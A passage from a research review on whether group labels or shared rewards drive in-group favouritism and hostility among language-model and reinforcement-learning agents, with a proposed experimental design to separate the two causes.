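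Labels divided the agents even though they shared a goal. But the measure records which agents agree with each other, not which ones they vote out, so it doesn't show that they turned on outsiders. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in whom agents believe. Agents accepted wrong answers more often from peers with personas like their own, and most of this bias disappeared when the researchers removed the persona descriptions.

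### Threats to resources and threats to values

If a group label alone doesn't cause hostility, competition for resources might. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a town of 25 language-model agents, split into two arbitrary groups, for three days. They repeatedly added statements to each agent's context that it felt the other group threatened its safety and resources, its values and traditions, both, or neither.

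Threats to safety and resources had about twice as much effect on hostile actions as threats to values, with regression coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16. When agents already faced a threat to their safety and resources, adding a threat to their values made almost no difference. Threats to values did increase bias toward the agent's own group, and they affected hostile actions almost entirely through that bias.

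The groups still had names in the version without threats, but the agents' interactions were mostly neutral and cooperative. This suggests that a name alone causes little hostility, although these agents also read explicit statements that they did not feel threatened.

The study separates material concerns from identity, but it doesn't distinguish concerns about resources from concerns about physical safety. It also varied what agents believed about the other group rather than how scarce resources actually were. By contrast, a learning agent in Harvest discovers competition when another agent eats an apple it could have eaten.

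### A prompt is not a reward signal

Unlike rewards in reinforcement learning, the points in these language-model experiments didn't change the models. An agent could read that giving reduced its points and take this into account, but it hadn't learned to do so by losing points in earlier games. Even telling a model that points were pooled would test how it responds to a description of group reward, not what it would learn from training on group reward.

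Language models may also copy favouritism from human text, including descriptions of the minimal-group experiment itself. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares the well-known version of that experiment with an altered one. In two conditions, the model's favouritism index fell from 0.22–0.25 in the well-known version to 0.13–0.15 in the altered one. In one condition, the model refused to allocate points by group in 24% of trials.

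In Wang and colleagues' experiment, favouritism toward humans disappeared, which also fits a learned social rule better than a response to payoffs. But Chen points out that a model simply reproducing the minimal-group findings wouldn't favour outsiders after seeing its own group do so. Language models may have learned from text to follow group behaviour in general, which wouldn't always reproduce the human result.

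Trained agents can learn to use labels too. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose partners in a social dilemma. The agents relied on visible features that correlated with a partner's suitability rather than the features that determined it. They relied less on the correlated features when the correlation in training was weaker or when they had recurrent networks, which give an agent a form of memory.

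In an ordinary group-reward experiment, team colours show an agent exactly whose apples count toward its reward. The agent may learn to attack agents of another colour because of the payoff, and then keep attacking them when colour no longer indicates whose apples count. The label and the payoff can therefore both contribute to the same behaviour.

### Separating the two causes

The obvious control varies the reward rule and the visibility of groups independently:

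| | Membership hidden | Membership visible |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Neither cause | Label alone |
| Group reward | Shared payoff alone | Both, as in most team experiments |

Researchers would count hits per available target, inside and outside the group, in all four conditions. But if agents with group reward and hidden membership hit insiders and outsiders at the same rate, the payoff may have given them no reason to discriminate, or they may just have been unable to tell the two apart.

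Researchers could test the shared payoff alone by giving each agent its own permanent colour and no team markings. An agent on group reward could then learn from experience whose apples increase its reward. If it attacked outsiders more than partners, and agents on individual reward with the same colours showed no such pattern, the shared payoff would be enough to turn agents against outsiders. To test labels alone, researchers would add team markings under individual reward and assign them at random in each episode, so that agents could not use them to predict how particular agents behave.

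Another version would put agents with different team markings in the same reward-sharing group, so that the two causes conflict. If an agent spared its reward partners, that would point to the payoff, and if it spared agents with its own marking, that would point to the label. Del Giudice and colleagues used false labels to do something similar with language models.

Existing Prisoner's Dilemma experiments partly separate the effect of shared payoff from that of a group label. Rosseau and colleagues' agents could recognize only individuals, but they still favoured close relatives, so shared payoff was enough in that case without a group label. Radke and colleagues also kept agents in teams when each was rewarded individually. Those agents defected on everyone, so the label alone didn't make them favour their teammates.

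That last result is weaker than it looks, because agents that defect against everyone can't favour their own group by withdrawing cooperation from outsiders. In Montrey and Shultz's repeated game, where selfish agents did cooperate, the label had a large effect. A label could also matter in Harvest, because agents rewarded individually can learn either to attack a competitor or to leave it alone.

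None of the Harvest or Cleanup experiments described here makes this comparison. Researchers could run it with prompted language models in OpenSocialJax, where such models already play both games, but Guo and colleagues say that training agents to adapt to the suite's hidden rules remains an open challenge. Trained agents would be easier to test in an ordinary version of Harvest with fixed rules.
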